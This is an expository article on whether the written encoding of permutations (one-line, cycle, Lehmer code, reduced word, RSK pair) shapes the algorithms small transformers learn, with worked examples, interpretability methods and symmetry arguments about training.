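# Whether some input encodings lead neural networks to learn more interpretable algorithms, and how to test it

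## What is being asked, and why might the written form of an input matter?

A permutation is a rearrangement of the numbers from 1 to n, and mathematicians write permutations in several ways. For example, one permutation of five numbers sends 1 to 3, 2 to 1, 3 to 2, 4 to 5 and 5 to 4. One-line notation lists those values in order, as 31254. Cycle notation follows each number until it returns to its starting point, which gives (1 3 2)(4 5). Anyone who has one form can work out the other.

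Suppose a researcher trains two copies of a small neural network to answer the same question about permutations. One copy receives the permutations as lists and the other receives them as cycles, and both learn to answer correctly. Each network has learned a procedure that nobody designed. Would a person find one procedure easier to work out and explain than the other, and if so, would the way the permutations were written be the reason?

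The question belongs to mechanistic interpretability, which *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes as the study of a network's internal mechanisms in relation to its behaviour. The field exists because the people who build a network specify how it learns but not what it learns. Many of its papers use "representation" for both the written form of an input and the network's internal activity. *PermuFormer* (Kvinge, 2026), a paper on a network trained on permutations, calls the written form of an object an *encoding* and reserves "representation" for the internal activity. An *internal representation* is the pattern of activity by which a network holds information about its input. A *learned algorithm* is the sequence of steps by which the trained network gets from input to answer.

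### The same information in another form

The idea that notation affects calculation is older than modern neural networks. In *The Philosophy and the Approach*, the first chapter of *Vision* (1982), the neuroscientist David Marr explained that every notation makes some facts explicit and leaves others less visible, so that they may be hard to recover. His example was the number thirty-seven. The Arabic numeral 37 shows it as three tens and a seven, while the binary numeral 100101 shows it as 32 plus 4 plus 1. Arabic numerals make it easy to see whether a number is a power of 10 but harder to see whether it is a power of 2, and binary numerals do the opposite.

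Marr pointed out that the choice of algorithm often depends heavily on the notation, but that even a fixed notation usually leaves several algorithms open. Adding column by column, with a carry, makes sense for 37 and 25 but not for XXXVII and XXV, where the natural method is to pool the symbols, then trade five X's for an L and two V's for an X. No one has to use the natural method, though. The encoding makes some algorithms more convenient than others without determining which one a learner will end up with, so the question needs experiments.

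Larkin and Simon (1987), in *Why a Diagram is (Sometimes) Worth Ten Thousand Words*, call two forms *informationally equivalent* if everything in each can be inferred from the other. The forms are also *computationally equivalent* if whatever can be inferred easily and quickly from either one can be inferred easily and quickly from the other. Simon, in *On the Forms of Mental Representation* (1978), illustrated the difference with a rectangle twice as long as it is high. One line cuts it into two squares and another runs from corner to corner. To find out whether the lines cross inside the rectangle, someone with only a list of statements and the axioms of geometry must prove a theorem, someone with coordinates must solve a pair of equations, and someone with a drawing can just look.

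Larkin and Simon stress that how easy a form is to use depends on the operations available to act on it as well as on the form itself. Their examples include Serbian and Croatian, which they treat as nearly the same spoken language. Readers of each struggle with the other's newspaper because one is printed in Cyrillic letters and the other in Roman ones. For neural networks, two sets of operations matter. The network processes its input with whatever operations its architecture makes easy, while the person who later studies the network relies on habits learned from textbooks. An encoding that suits mathematicians might suit a network badly, or the reverse.

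A system can also translate an awkward input form into a more convenient one. Marr describes how general-purpose computers convert decimal input into binary, calculate, and convert back, whereas pocket calculators mostly work in decimal throughout. In principle, a neural network could do either. If it learns to convert every encoding into the same internal form in its first steps, most of the learned algorithm will be the same whichever encoding the researcher picks. If it works directly on the symbols it receives, the encoding could shape the whole algorithm.

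### Inside a small transformer

The recent experiments with permutations mostly use transformers, the type of network behind today's language models. A transformer takes its input as a sequence of *tokens*, symbols from a fixed vocabulary. For 31254, the tokens could be the five digits; the cycle form also needs tokens for the brackets. The network uses a learned table to assign each token a vector (a list of numbers), called its *embedding*, and also encodes the token's position in the sequence. This gives one vector per position, and the rest of the network updates these vectors in stages called *layers*.

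A typical layer does two kinds of work. *Attention heads* move information between positions. From the vector at each position *i*, a head uses learned weights to compute three shorter vectors: a query *q*, a key *k* and a value *v*. In the notation of *Transformers Learn the Mestre-Nagao Heuristic* (2026), a study of a transformer trained on data about elliptic curves, the head then calculates

$$\alpha_{ij} = \operatorname{softmax}\left(\frac{q_i \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d_{\text{head}}}}\right), \qquad z_i = \sum_j \alpha_{ij} v_j.$$

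The first formula compares the query at position *i* with the key at each position *j* and turns the scores into positive weights that add up to 1 (the number under the root is the length of the query and key vectors). The second uses these weights to average the values, so the result contains mainly information from the positions that matched best. The survey *Not All Attention Is Equal* (2026) describes a well-known case, the induction head. When the current token has appeared earlier in the sequence, this head attends to the token right after that earlier occurrence and copies it.

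A *multilayer perceptron*, or MLP, does the other kind of work. It is a simple network that transforms the vector at each position independently. After the last layer, a final step turns the result into an answer. Training sets the *weights*, the numbers that govern all these calculations. The *activations* are the numbers these calculations produce for a particular input.

Such models can be tiny by current standards. In *Can Small Transformers Learn the Language of Coxeter Groups?*, Grigsby, Lin and colleagues (2026) used vectors of 256 numbers, a single attention layer with four heads, and one MLP layer 1,024 units wide. Their task concerned the symmetries of a tiling of the plane by triangles, with each symmetry written as a string in a three-letter alphabet. Kvinge's PermuFormer has twelve layers and 75 million weights, but is still far smaller than a commercial language model.

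The encoding could change what even a single attention head has to do. To find where a permutation sends 4, a head reading the list must attend to the fourth position, whatever token is there. A head reading the cycles must find the token 4 and attend to the token on its right, or to the start of the cycle if a closing bracket comes next.

### Working out a learned algorithm

Reverse engineering a neural network means recovering the algorithm it has learned. *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases* (Olah, 2022) compares this to analyzing a compiled computer program without its source code. The weights correspond to the program and the activations to its memory. In both cases, the analyst has no variable names and must first decide how to divide the memory into meaningful pieces, then work out what each piece means. This is much easier when the memory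 layout is convenient than when it is strange.

*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) divides the work of interpreting a network into three steps: break the network into simpler parts, form hypotheses about what the parts do, and test the hypotheses. Mathematical tasks are popular because, as Grigsby and colleagues point out, an analyst can check a proposed mechanism against a known algorithm. But the network may have learned a different algorithm. Sharkey and colleagues give the example of modular addition, the arithmetic of a clock face, on which 9 plus 5 gives 2. People might solve it with simple carries, but a small transformer learned a method based on Fourier transforms, which researchers understood only in retrospect.

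Three tools come up repeatedly. One is the *linear probe*, a linear model trained to read some quantity from a network's activations, such as the number of *inversions* (pairs of entries in the wrong order) in a permutation. A successful probe shows that the information is present in those activations and easy to extract, but it cannot show that the network uses it. Barez and colleagues note that probing studies catalogued a wide range of such information between 2016 and 2019, and they urge caution in drawing conclusions from its presence.

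*Ablation* means removing or overwriting part of a network, say by setting one head's output to zero, and measuring how much worse the network performs. *Seeing is Believing* (2023), for example, ablates some of a network's parallel modules and recomputes its accuracy. A drop in accuracy shows that the network's answers depend on the ablated part, but not what that part computes.

An *interchange intervention* tests a more specific claim. Suppose a network counts inversions, and an analyst believes one group of activations holds the number of later entries smaller than the first entry. For 31254 that number is 2, because 1 and 2 both come after 3, and the total number of inversions is 3, because 5 also comes before 4. The analyst runs the network on 12345, where the right answer is 0, but replaces the group's activations with their values from the run on 31254. If the hypothesis is correct,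 the network should now answer 2, which is the right answer for neither input. This result would be good evidence that the activations play the hypothesized role on the inputs tested, but it would not show that the account is complete or rule out rival accounts that predict the same answers.

### Learning, algorithm and understanding

An input encoding might change how well a network learns, which algorithm it learns, or how easily a person can understand that algorithm. These possibilities are easy to confuse, but one being true does not imply that the next is.

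How well a network learns is the simplest of these to measure, by its accuracy on new examples, the number of examples it needs or the length of training. But more than one algorithm can produce good accuracy. *The Clock and the Pizza* (2023) examined networks trained on modular addition and found several algorithms, which varied with the architecture and the random starting weights. *From Neurons to Neutrons* (Kitouni, Nolte and colleagues, 2024) adds that a single network sometimes runs several algorithms at once. This variation appears even when the encoding stays the same. So if a network trained on lists learns one algorithm and a network trained on cycles learns another, an experimenter cannot yet attribute the difference to the encoding, because two networks trained on lists might have differed just as much.

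A model's performance is sometimes related to the algorithm it learns. In *(How) Do Language Models Track State?* (2025), language models had to multiply out sequences of permutations, and those that learned one algorithm tended to generalize better and train faster than those that learned another. Accuracy can therefore provide some, though fairly weak, evidence of which algorithm a model learned.

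Two networks with different algorithms may be equally easy to understand. *Generating Interpretable Networks using Hypernetworks* (2023) produced a family of algorithms, all of which its researchers could interpret in hindsight, although some were less intuitive than others. The same algorithm may also be easy to recover from one network and hard to recover from another. The networks in *A PyTorch Library of Turing-Complete Neural Networks* (2026) are readable by construction, since every weight has a known function. A trained network that implements the same function may have its neurons reordered, rescaled and entangled, and the paper treats the huge number of possible orderings as a fundamental limit on interpretation. That seems too strong, because reordering neurons doesn't change what each one computes. Entanglement is the more serious obstacle, and it resembles Olah's strange memory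 layouts. An encoding might in principle affect the layout without changing the algorithm, and so make the network easier or harder to understand.

The word "interpretable" can also mislead. *Learning Distributions over Permutations and Rankings with Factorized Representations* (2025) trains models on several permutation encodings and describes the results as highly interpretable, but this description applies to the models' outputs, the probability distributions they learn. A person could understand those distributions without knowing how the network computes them.

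### Where the question arose and why it matters

*Permutations as a testbed for studying the effect of input representations*, a paper from the 2025 International Conference on Machine Learning, proposes a systematic way to study input encodings. It argues that researchers have paid less attention to how data reaches a network than to training methods and data curation, and that outside text, they often have trouble telling whether a task is hard or its format is awkward. Permutations help because each one has several natural encodings. The paper frames its question in terms of task difficulty and how well networks learn.

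A year later, Scullen, Kvinge and Jenne (2026) moved on to the algorithms in *Probing the effect of data representation on transformer learning*. They trained small transformers on different encodings of the same permutations, then compared the networks using linear probes, ablations of attention heads, and measures of how similar their internal representations are. They offer the set-up as a testbed for interpretability research on when networks trained on different encodings learn the same mechanism. Similarity between two networks doesn't show that either is easy to understand, since both can be opaque.

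Changing the input encoding is of practical interest mostly because it takes little work. Barez and colleagues list other ways to make networks easier to read from the start, such as training them to use few weights or few attention connections, or replacing their basic operations. *Seeing is Believing* trains networks to be modular, and one that learned to combine permutations of four items had a single neuron for parity, with the value 1 when the number of inversions is even and −1 when it is odd. All of these methods alter the training procedure or the architecture, whereas changing the encoding takes only a short conversion program, run before training. Kvinge generated 39.8 million training examples, across six encodings, in about half an hour on a laptop. Comparing encodings requires a new training run for each one, but small transformers need only a modest amount of compute. Researchers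 can use this approach only when they control the input and the object has more than one reasonable written form.

The answer would also affect how far to trust existing results. If encodings can change the algorithms networks learn, an explanation of how networks perform a task may partly describe how they handle a particular encoding when all the networks studied were trained on it. One check would be to repeat the analysis with the same objects encoded differently.

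## How does the way a permutation is written change the work needed to answer a question about it?

Kvinge trained PermuFormer on six encodings and used the permutation 31254 to illustrate them. A permutation σ of n items sends each position i to a value σ(i) and never repeats a value. The set of all such permutations, S_n, has n! = n × (n−1) × … × 1 members, which is 120 for n = 5 and 39,916,800 for n = 11, the largest size in PermuFormer's training data. Anyone who knows n can work out the other five encodings from any one of them, so the six are informationally equivalent in Larkin and Simon's terms, but they are far from computationally equivalent.

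### Six ways to write 31254

The first two encodings are one-line notation, 31254, and cycle notation, (1 3 2)(4 5), in which each pair of brackets holds one loop. A number that σ leaves in place is a *fixed point*. It forms a loop of its own, which many writers leave out of cycle notation.

Two more encodings count inversions, the pairs of entries in the wrong order. The *Lehmer code* gives, for each position, the number of later entries that are smaller. The 3 in position 1 has two smaller entries after it and the 5 in position 4 has one, so the code is (2,0,0,1,0). The *inversion vector* gives, for each value, the number of larger entries that come before it. The values 1, 2 and 4 each have one, so the vector is (1,1,0,1,0). Both encodings count the same inversions but group them differently.

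Papers don't use the names of these encodings consistently. *Theoretical and Empirical Analysis of Lehmer Codes to Search Permutation Spaces* (Ma, Santucci and Witt, 2026) uses "inversion vector" and "Lehmer code" as synonyms. *Learning Distributions over Permutations and Rankings with Factorized Representations* also defines a left-hand Lehmer code, which counts the larger entries to the left of each position and turns 31254 into (0,1,1,0,1). Kvinge's paper includes a guide to PermuFormer's formats, written by a language model for a test of commercial models, that mistakenly describes the inversion vector in terms that define the Lehmer code. The guide's example, 321, doesn't reveal the mistake because its inversion vector and Lehmer code are both (2,1,0).

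To turn a Lehmer code back into one-line notation, we list the unused values in increasing order and read each entry as the number of values to skip before taking one. For (2,0,0,1,0), we skip two of 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and take 3. The next two entries are 0, so we take the smallest unused value each time, first 1 and then 2. We then skip one of 4, 5 and take 5, which leaves 4, so the permutation is 3, 1, 2, 5, 4. The value each entry stands for therefore depends on all the entries before it. But as *Learning Distributions over Permutations and Rankings with Factorized Representations* points out, the entries don't constrain one another. In a permutation of n values, position i of the code can hold any number from 0 to n − i, whereas the entries in one-line notation must all differ.

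A *reduced word* is a shortest list of swaps of neighbouring items that produces the permutation. The letter s_i swaps the entries in positions i and i+1. Applied to 12345 from left to right, the word s2 s1 s4 gives 13245, then 31245, then 31254. No shorter word produces 31254, because it has three inversions and each swap of neighbours changes the number of inversions by exactly one. This word can be constructed from the Lehmer code. The code's first entry, 2, moves the 3 two places to the left using s2 s1, and its fourth entry, 1, moves the 5 one place to the left using s4.

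The sixth encoding comes from the Robinson–Schensted–Knuth (RSK) procedure, which converts a permutation into two tables of numbers with the same shape, P and Q. The procedure inserts the entries 3, 1, 2, 5, 4 into P one at a time. A new number goes at the end of the first row if it is larger than every number in that row. Otherwise, it replaces the first larger number, which then enters the next row by the same rule. Each insertion adds one box to P, and Q records the step at which each box appeared.

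| Number inserted | What happens | P (rows separated by /) | Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | starts the first row | 3 | 1 |
| 1 | displaces 3, which starts the second row | 1 / 3 | 1 / 2 |
| 2 | joins the end of the first row | 1 2 / 3 | 1 3 / 2 |
| 5 | joins the end of the first row | 1 2 5 / 3 | 1 3 4 / 2 |
| 4 | displaces 5, which joins the second row | 1 2 4 / 3 5 | 1 3 4 / 2 5 |

The final tables have three boxes in the first row and two in the second, so the *shape* is (3,2). Anyone with both tables can run the procedure backwards. The 5 in Q marks the last box to appear, which is the second one in the second row. P also has a 5 in that box, and it must have moved down from the first row when the 4 displaced it, so the last entry of the permutation was 4.

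### A matrix and a single token

Researchers also use two forms outside Kvinge's six. A *permutation matrix* is a square grid of zeros and ones in which row i has a single 1, in column σ(i). For 31254 it is

$$\begin{pmatrix}0&0&1&0&0\\1&0&0&0&0\\0&1&0&0&0\\0&0&0&0&1\\0&0&0&1&0\end{pmatrix}.$$

When a permutation is written as a matrix, standard matrix operations answer several questions about it. Multiplying two matrices composes their permutations, reflecting a matrix across its main diagonal gives the inverse, and the determinant is 1 for an even permutation and −1 for an odd one. In practice, the matrix is close to one-line notation. To feed tokens to a simple MLP, Kvinge one-hot encoded them, replacing each token with a row of zeros containing a single 1. Doing this to the list 31254 produces the rows of its matrix laid end to end.

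The other form gives each permutation its own token. One natural choice is the permutation's place in dictionary order, counting from zero, which can be calculated from the Lehmer code: 2×4! + 0×3! + 0×2! + 1×1! + 0 = 49. The token has no parts for a network to read, so the network has to learn what each token means from training examples. Questions about a single permutation therefore can't test generalization, because the network has learned nothing about the token of a permutation left out of training. Composition can still test it, because S_5 has 14,400 ordered pairs of permutations, and an experimenter can hold back some pairs while still training the network on all 120 tokens.

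### Seven questions and how to answer them

The *length* of a permutation is its number of inversions, here 3. A reduced word has that many letters, and the entries of the Lehmer code (2+0+0+1+0) and the inversion vector (1+1+0+1+0) each add up to it. With one-line notation, the simplest method is to compare every pair of entries, which takes n(n−1)/2 comparisons. For five items that is ten comparisons, and here three of the pairs are in the wrong order. Sorting methods need fewer comparisons on long lists. Someone given the cycles or the RSK pair would normally convert them to one-line notation first. PermuFormer's training data include length and the number of inversions as separate tasks, although they are the same quantity. The network has to write out an intermediate step before each answer, and Kvinge chose a reduced word for one task and the inversion vector for the other.

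*Parity* is whether the length is even or odd, so any method for finding the length also gives the parity. Parity can also be found from the cycles, because building a cycle of k numbers takes k − 1 swaps of two items, neighbours or not, and every swap flips the parity. The permutation therefore has the same parity as n minus the number of cycles, which here is 5 − 2 = 3, so it is odd. Counting the cycles with an even number of members gives the same answer, since (4 5) is the only one here.

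For the RSK pair, *Permutation sign under the Robinson-Schensted-Knuth correspondence* proves a formula that avoids reconstructing the permutation:

$$\operatorname{sign}(\sigma)=\operatorname{sign}(P)\cdot\operatorname{sign}(Q)\cdot(-1)^{e}.$$

The sign is 1 for an even permutation and −1 for an odd one. The sign of a table is the sign of the list obtained by reading it row by row from the top, and e is the total length of the second row, the fourth row and so on. In the example, P gives the list 12435, which has one inversion, so its sign is −1. Q gives 13425, which has two, so its sign is 1. The second row has two boxes, so e = 2 and (−1)^e = 1. The product is (−1) × 1 × 1 = −1, so the permutation is odd, as it should be. When the tables have at most two rows, a simpler rule is that the permutation is odd if the second-row entries of both tables plus the length of that row add up to an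 odd number. Here the total is 3 + 5 + 2 + 5 + 2 = 17, which is odd.

The *number of cycles* is 2. In cycle notation, this is the number of bracket pairs, provided fixed points are included. From one-line notation, the solver has to trace the cycles. From a reduced word, the solver can start with n separate cycles and update them letter by letter, since each swap either joins two cycles or splits one. In s2 s1 s4, every letter joins two cycles, so five become two. In s1 s2 s1, which produces 321, the last letter splits a cycle, so the count goes from three to two to one and back to two. The solver therefore has to track which numbers share a cycle, not just count letters.

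An *increasing subsequence* is a selection of entries, not necessarily neighbours, that increase from left to right. The longest ones in 31254 are 1 2 5 and 1 2 4, which have three entries each. The length of the longest increasing subsequence always equals the length of the first row of the RSK shape. A simple way to find this length from one-line notation is *patience sorting*, which *Random Matrices, the Ulam Problem, Directed Polymers & Growth Models* describes as a card game. The player takes the numbers in order and puts each one on the first pile whose top number is larger, or starts a new pile if there is none. Here 3 starts a pile and 1 goes on top of it, 2 starts a second pile, 5 starts a third, and 4 goes on top of 5. The number of piles, three, is the length of the longest increasing subsequence. The top cards are now 1, 2 and 4, which is the first row of P. *Combinatorics of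 patience sorting piles* explains that the top cards always match this row, because the game is nearly the same as the first-row part of RSK insertion.

A *descent* is a position whose entry is larger than the next one. In 31254 the descents are 1 and 4, since 3 is larger than 1 and 5 is larger than 4. The same comparison works on the Lehmer code, (2,0,0,1,0), which drops after positions 1 and 4. In the RSK pair, i is a descent exactly when i+1 lies in a lower row of Q than i does. Here 2 lies below 1 and 5 lies below 4, while 3 and 4 are in the first row. A reduced word is less direct because i is a descent when any reduced word for the permutation ends in s_i, even if the given one doesn't. The word s2 s1 s4 ends in s4, and swapping its last two letters gives s2 s4 s1, but no rearrangement puts s2 at the end. The inversion vector drops after its second and fourth entries, which gives the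 descents of the inverse permutation instead.

The *inverse* undoes a permutation. Since σ sends 1 to 3, the inverse sends 3 to 1, and the inverse of 31254 is 23154. Finding it from one-line notation means writing each position number in the place given by the value at that position. In the other encodings, the work also depends on how the answer is written. If the answer uses the same encoding as the input, cycle notation only needs each cycle reversed, which gives (1 2 3)(4 5), a reduced word only needs to be read backwards, as s4 s1 s2, and an RSK pair only needs its two tables exchanged. A Lehmer code has to be converted to one-line notation, inverted, and converted back. But the Lehmer code of a permutation is the inversion vector of its inverse, so if the answer may be an inversion vector, the input can be copied unchanged.

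*Composition* applies one permutation after another. In Kvinge's convention, στ means "first τ, then σ". SageMath's *Permutations*, the documentation of a standard free program for such calculations, lists separate functions for the two orders. Let τ be 21345, which swaps 1 and 2. In one-line notation, composing takes n look-ups: the entries of τ are 2, 1, 3, 4, 5, and looking each one up in σ gives 1, 3, 2, 5, 4. The opposite order gives 32154. In cycle notation, the solver follows each number through both permutations and gets (1)(2 3)(4 5). With words, one writes the two side by side and then shortens the result using the rules that *Learning the symmetric group* (2025) lists:

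$$s_i^2=1,\qquad s_is_j=s_js_i\ \text{ if } |i-j|\ge 2,\qquad s_is_{i+1}s_i=s_{i+1}s_is_{i+1}.$$

Here s2 s1 s4 s1 becomes s2 s1 s1 s4. The two adjacent copies of s1 cancel, leaving s2 s4, which turns 12345 into 13254, the same answer as before.

In the table, "Read" means the input nearly contains the answer, "Compute" means a known method works directly on the encoding, and "Convert" means the usual method first converts the input to another encoding. For inverse and composition, the answer has to be in the same encoding as the input.

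| Task and answer for 31254 | One-line notation | Cycle notation | Lehmer code | Inversion vector | Reduced word | RSK pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length: 3 | Compute: compare all pairs | Convert | Read: add the entries | Read: add the entries | Read: count the letters | Convert |
| Parity: odd | Compute: compare pairs or follow loops | Read: n minus number of cycles | Read: parity of the sum | Read: parity of the sum | Read: parity of the letter count | Compute: sign formula |
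| Number of cycles: 2 | Compute: follow the loops | Read: count bracket pairs | Convert | Convert | Compute: track joins and splits | Convert |
| Longest increasing subsequence: 3 | Compute: patience sorting | Convert | Convert | Convert | Convert | Read: length of first row |
| Descents: 1 and 4 | Read: compare neighbours | Convert | Read: compare neighbours | Convert | Compute: find possible last letters | Read: compare rows in Q |
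| Inverse: 23154 | Compute: exchange positions and values | Read: reverse each loop | Convert | Convert | Read: reverse the word | Read: exchange P and Q |
| Composition with 21345: 13254 | Compute: look up each value | Compute: follow each number | Convert | Convert | Compute: join and shorten | Convert |

"Convert" describes textbook practice, and a more direct method may exist. For example, the entry for parity and the RSK pair would also be "Convert" if the sign formula were not known. The labels describe the work for a person using pencil and paper, not for a transformer.

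### Why this suits an experiment

In most fields, changing the form of the data also changes their content. A photograph and a written description of the same street hold different information, so a difference between networks trained on them could come from either the form or the content. With permutations, as Scullen and colleagues put it, the underlying object stays fixed and only the input varies. The correct answers also stay the same, and they are exact and easy to compute. SageMath has functions for converting to all six encodings and calculating all seven answers, so an experimenter needs no human labels and avoids labelling errors.

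The table also supplies candidate algorithms to test against a trained network, and many of them produce intermediate quantities that an analyst can look for inside it. If a network finds longest increasing subsequences by patience sorting, its activations should at some point contain the top cards of the piles. If it computes parity from the cycles, it must represent which numbers share a cycle, whereas a network that adds up a Lehmer code doesn't need to.

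The most convenient encoding depends on the task. Reduced words are convenient for finding a permutation's length, and the RSK pair is convenient for finding the length of its longest increasing subsequence, but each needs a conversion for the other task. An experimenter could train networks on each encoding for each task. If the networks trained on reduced words were easier to explain on both tasks, that would suggest that some general property of the encoding helps. If the easier encoding changed with the task, the fit between encoding and task would be the likelier explanation.

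Some encodings also make it easier to vary the input in a controlled way. Changing a single entry of 31254 always produces something that isn't a permutation, such as 31255. Ma and colleagues studied evolutionary algorithms, which search for good solutions by making small random changes, and found that with Lehmer codes the search stays within the valid permutations without special handling. An analyst could use the same property to change one input token and know how the correct answer changes. For example, changing (2,0,0,1,0), the code of 31254, to (1,0,0,1,0), the code of 21354, reduces the length from 3 to 2.

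### Where the comparison is not clean

The cells marked "Read" pose the most serious difficulty. A program that converts 31254 into a reduced word has already done most of the computation needed to find its length, and the network only has to count the letters in the word. The network's learned algorithm may well be easy to explain, but partly because the hard steps happen in the conversion program. *Permutations as a testbed for studying the effect of input representations* sets out to separate the difficulty of a task from that of its format, and the two are hardest to separate in these cells. Parity offers a fairer comparison, because cycle notation and the Lehmer code both make it easy to compute, but by different rules.

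The encodings also differ in size. One-line notation, the Lehmer code and the inversion vector each use n numbers. Cycle notation adds a pair of brackets for each cycle, and an RSK pair uses 2n numbers plus marks to separate the rows. A reduced word can have from 0 to n(n−1)/2 letters. For n = 11, the average is 27.5 letters and the maximum is 55, compared with 11 numbers in one-line notation. A network might therefore do worse on reduced words because the inputs are longer, or it might get a permutation's length from the position of the last token without examining any letters. A reduced word also doesn't reveal n, since s2 s1 s4 could be a permutation of five items or a permutation of six that leaves the 6 in place. Kvinge solved that problem by starting every input with a token for n.

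Two of the encodings allow several ways to write the same permutation unless a convention picks one. Each loop can begin at any of its members and the loops can come in any order, so there are 3 × 2 × 2 = 12 ways to write (1 3 2)(4 5). The same permutation has three reduced words, s2 s1 s4, s2 s4 s1 and s4 s2 s1, while 54321 has 768. Kvinge followed SageMath's conventions. Every loop starts with its smallest member, the loops appear in order of those members, and the program derives a single reduced word for each permutation from its Lehmer code. PermuFormer's reduced words are therefore Lehmer codes in another form, and a similarity between networks trained on the two might come from this choice of reduced word.

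A different convention can remove some of the differences in size. *Random Permutation Codes* (2024) also starts each loop with its smallest member but orders the loops so that those members decrease, which gives (4 5)(1 3 2). The brackets are then unnecessary, because a new loop begins wherever a number is smaller than all the numbers before it. The result, 45132, is a cycle encoding with the same length and vocabulary as one-line notation. An experimenter comparing the two would no longer have to control for input length, but a network trained on both would need a marker showing which encoding each input uses, since 45132 is also the one-line notation of another permutation.

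## When can an encoding change what a network learns at all?

Some changes to the encoding provably make no difference to training. Suppose we train one transformer on permutations in one-line notation, and another on the same permutations with every digit v replaced by 6 − v, so that 31254 becomes 35412. The answers stay the same, so both networks are trained to answer that this permutation has three inversions. A person would find the second version unnatural, because 35412 has seven inversions, but the two versions are equally difficult for the network.

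### Renaming the tokens

Programs usually fill the embedding table at random, drawing each token's row independently from the same distribution. The initial rows therefore contain no information about the order of the digits, and the network has to learn from examples that 3 comes between 2 and 4.

Li, Zhang and Arora (2020), in *Why Are Convolutional Nets More Sample-Efficient than Fully-Connected Nets?*, give three conditions under which a change to the data has no effect on the outcome of training. They applied them to fully connected networks, but an embedding table meets them too:

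1. Take any network and move the rows of its table so that the row for v becomes the row for 6 − v. On renamed inputs, the new network has the same activations and gives the same answers as the old one did on the original inputs.
2. If two networks match in this way, a training step on matching examples changes the matching rows by the same amounts, because the optimizer (the rule that adjusts the weights) treats all rows alike. The networks still match after that step, and so after every later one.
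3. Because the rows are independent draws from one distribution, a table with its rows moved around is exactly as likely a starting point as the original.

Across all random starts, the two laboratories therefore get the same distribution of trained networks, apart from the order of the rows. Single runs may differ between the laboratories, as they do within one. The argument covers every renaming, so if each permutation has its own token, numbering the tokens in dictionary order is no better than numbering them at random.

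The argument fails if the embeddings come from earlier training, or if the network receives the digits as quantities, so that 3 lies between 2 and 4 from the start. It also fails if one table serves both input and output and the experimenter renames only the input. Reordering the positions in the same way for every input is harmless only if the position vectors are also independent random draws, every position can attend to every other, and the network reads its answer from all positions in the same way. Many transformers don't let every position attend to every other, because they use a *causal mask*, which stops each position from attending to later ones.

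No renaming turns one-line notation into the Lehmer code. The list 12345 has five different tokens, its Lehmer code is (0,0,0,0,0), and a renaming can't merge different tokens into one. So the argument doesn't rule out different effects for these two encodings, or for most pairs of encodings in the previous section. The encodings in that section differ in length, which affects how many positions the network has to combine. They also divide information differently among positions. For example, one-line notation gives each value directly, while the meaning of a Lehmer digit depends on the digits before it.

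Encodings also differ in whether a symbol plays more than one role. In an RSK pair, a 3 stands for a value in P but for a step in Q. Using separate symbols for the two tables would split one token into two rather than just rename it, so it could affect training. Encodings differ in redundancy as well. If a permutation is written as a list, you can recover a missing entry from the others, but you usually can't with a Lehmer code.

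### Rotating the inputs

In a fully connected network, every neuron in the first layer takes a weighted sum of all the input numbers. Suppose such a network starts from independent Gaussian weights (random draws from a bell curve) and learns by plain gradient descent, which moves the weights a small step in the direction that reduces the error fastest. Then replacing every training and test input x with Qx, where Q is any rotation, doesn't change the distribution of the network's predictions. Rotations here include reflections and reorderings of the coordinates.

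Li and colleagues illustrate this with linear regression. Let the columns of X be the training inputs, y the correct answers, w the weights and η the step size. Gradient descent repeats the update

$$w_{t+1}=w_t-\eta X(X^{\top}w_t-y).$$

Now suppose someone else trains on QX and starts from Qw₀. Because QᵀQ is the identity matrix, their update gives

$$Qw_t-\eta QX(X^{\top}Q^{\top}Qw_t-y)=Q\left[w_t-\eta X(X^{\top}w_t-y)\right]=Qw_{t+1}.$$

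The second set of weights remains a rotated copy of the first, and the predictions agree because (Qw)ᵀ(Qx) = wᵀx. With Gaussian starting weights, Qw₀ is exactly as likely as w₀, so the argument doesn't require choosing the rotated start deliberately. The same reasoning applies to each first-layer neuron in a deeper network.

Inverting a permutation transposes its matrix, which only reorders the entries. A fully connected network that receives those entries as one long vector must therefore learn any task equally well whether the input encodes σ or its inverse. A transformer that receives one row per position may learn better from one than the other, because transposing the matrix swaps positions with tokens.

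Rotations also preserve inner products, so comparing inner products is a quick way to test whether the theorem applies to two encodings. For one-hot inputs, the inner product is the number of positions at which two inputs agree. The lists 31254 and 12345 agree at no position, but their Lehmer codes, (2,0,0,1,0) and (0,0,0,0,0), agree at three. So no rotation turns one encoding into the other, and the choice between them could matter even for a fully connected network.

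Because of this symmetry, the network can't take advantage of the coordinates in which a rule is simple. Li and colleagues give an example that they trace to Andrew Ng's 2004 work. Each input has d coordinates, of which one is 1 or −1 and the rest are zero. The answer is the sign of the nonzero coordinate, a rule that a person could guess from a few examples. If the network has trained on fewer than d/2 examples, there is at least an even chance that a new input has its nonzero value in a coordinate where none of them did. The network does no better than chance on such inputs, so it is wrong at least a quarter of the time overall.

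The result doesn't hold for Adam, the optimizer researchers commonly use for transformers. Adam divides each weight's step by a running estimate of the size of that weight's gradients, which it computes by squaring each coordinate separately. Singh (2026) points out in *The Loss Does Not See the Basis, but Adam Does* that squaring the coordinates and then rotating gives a different result from rotating and then squaring. Suppose the first gradient is (1, 0). Adam's first step is then proportional to (1, 0). Rotating the problem by 45 degrees makes the gradient about (0.71, 0.71), but Adam's step becomes proportional to (1, 1), which is 41 percent longer. Reordering the coordinates or flipping their signs changes Adam's steps in the same way, so the results on renaming tokens and inverting permutations hold for Adam too.

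Singh also trained pairs of transformers that started out computing the same function, but with the query and key weights of one rotated inside each attention head. The two remained indistinguishable under plain gradient descent. Under Adam they diverged at the first step, and by the end of training the matrices that determine their attention scores differed by 56 percent. This shows that Adam's results depend on a choice of coordinates that does not affect plain gradient descent. However, the rotations were inside the network rather than in its input, and networks with different weights may still use the same algorithm.

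### Symbols missing from the training data

Symmetry can also prevent a network from applying a rule to new symbols. In *Invariance, encodings, and generalization*, Brugiapaglia, Liu and Tupper (2021) imagine telling people that AA, GG, LL and MM are good words and AG, LM, GL and MA are bad. Most people would conclude that YY is good and YZ is bad. A fully connected network with one-hot encoded letters can't learn this distinction, however many layers it has.

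The proof takes one line. Let L(D, w) be the rating that a network gives to the word w after training on the data D, and let τ be the operation that exchanges Y and Z in the second place of a word. The training words contain neither letter, so τ(D) = D. With one-hot letters, τ only reorders coordinates, so applying it to both the training data and the test word leaves the rating unchanged. Therefore

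$$L(D,\text{YZ})=L(\tau(D),\tau(\text{YY}))=L(D,\text{YY}).$$

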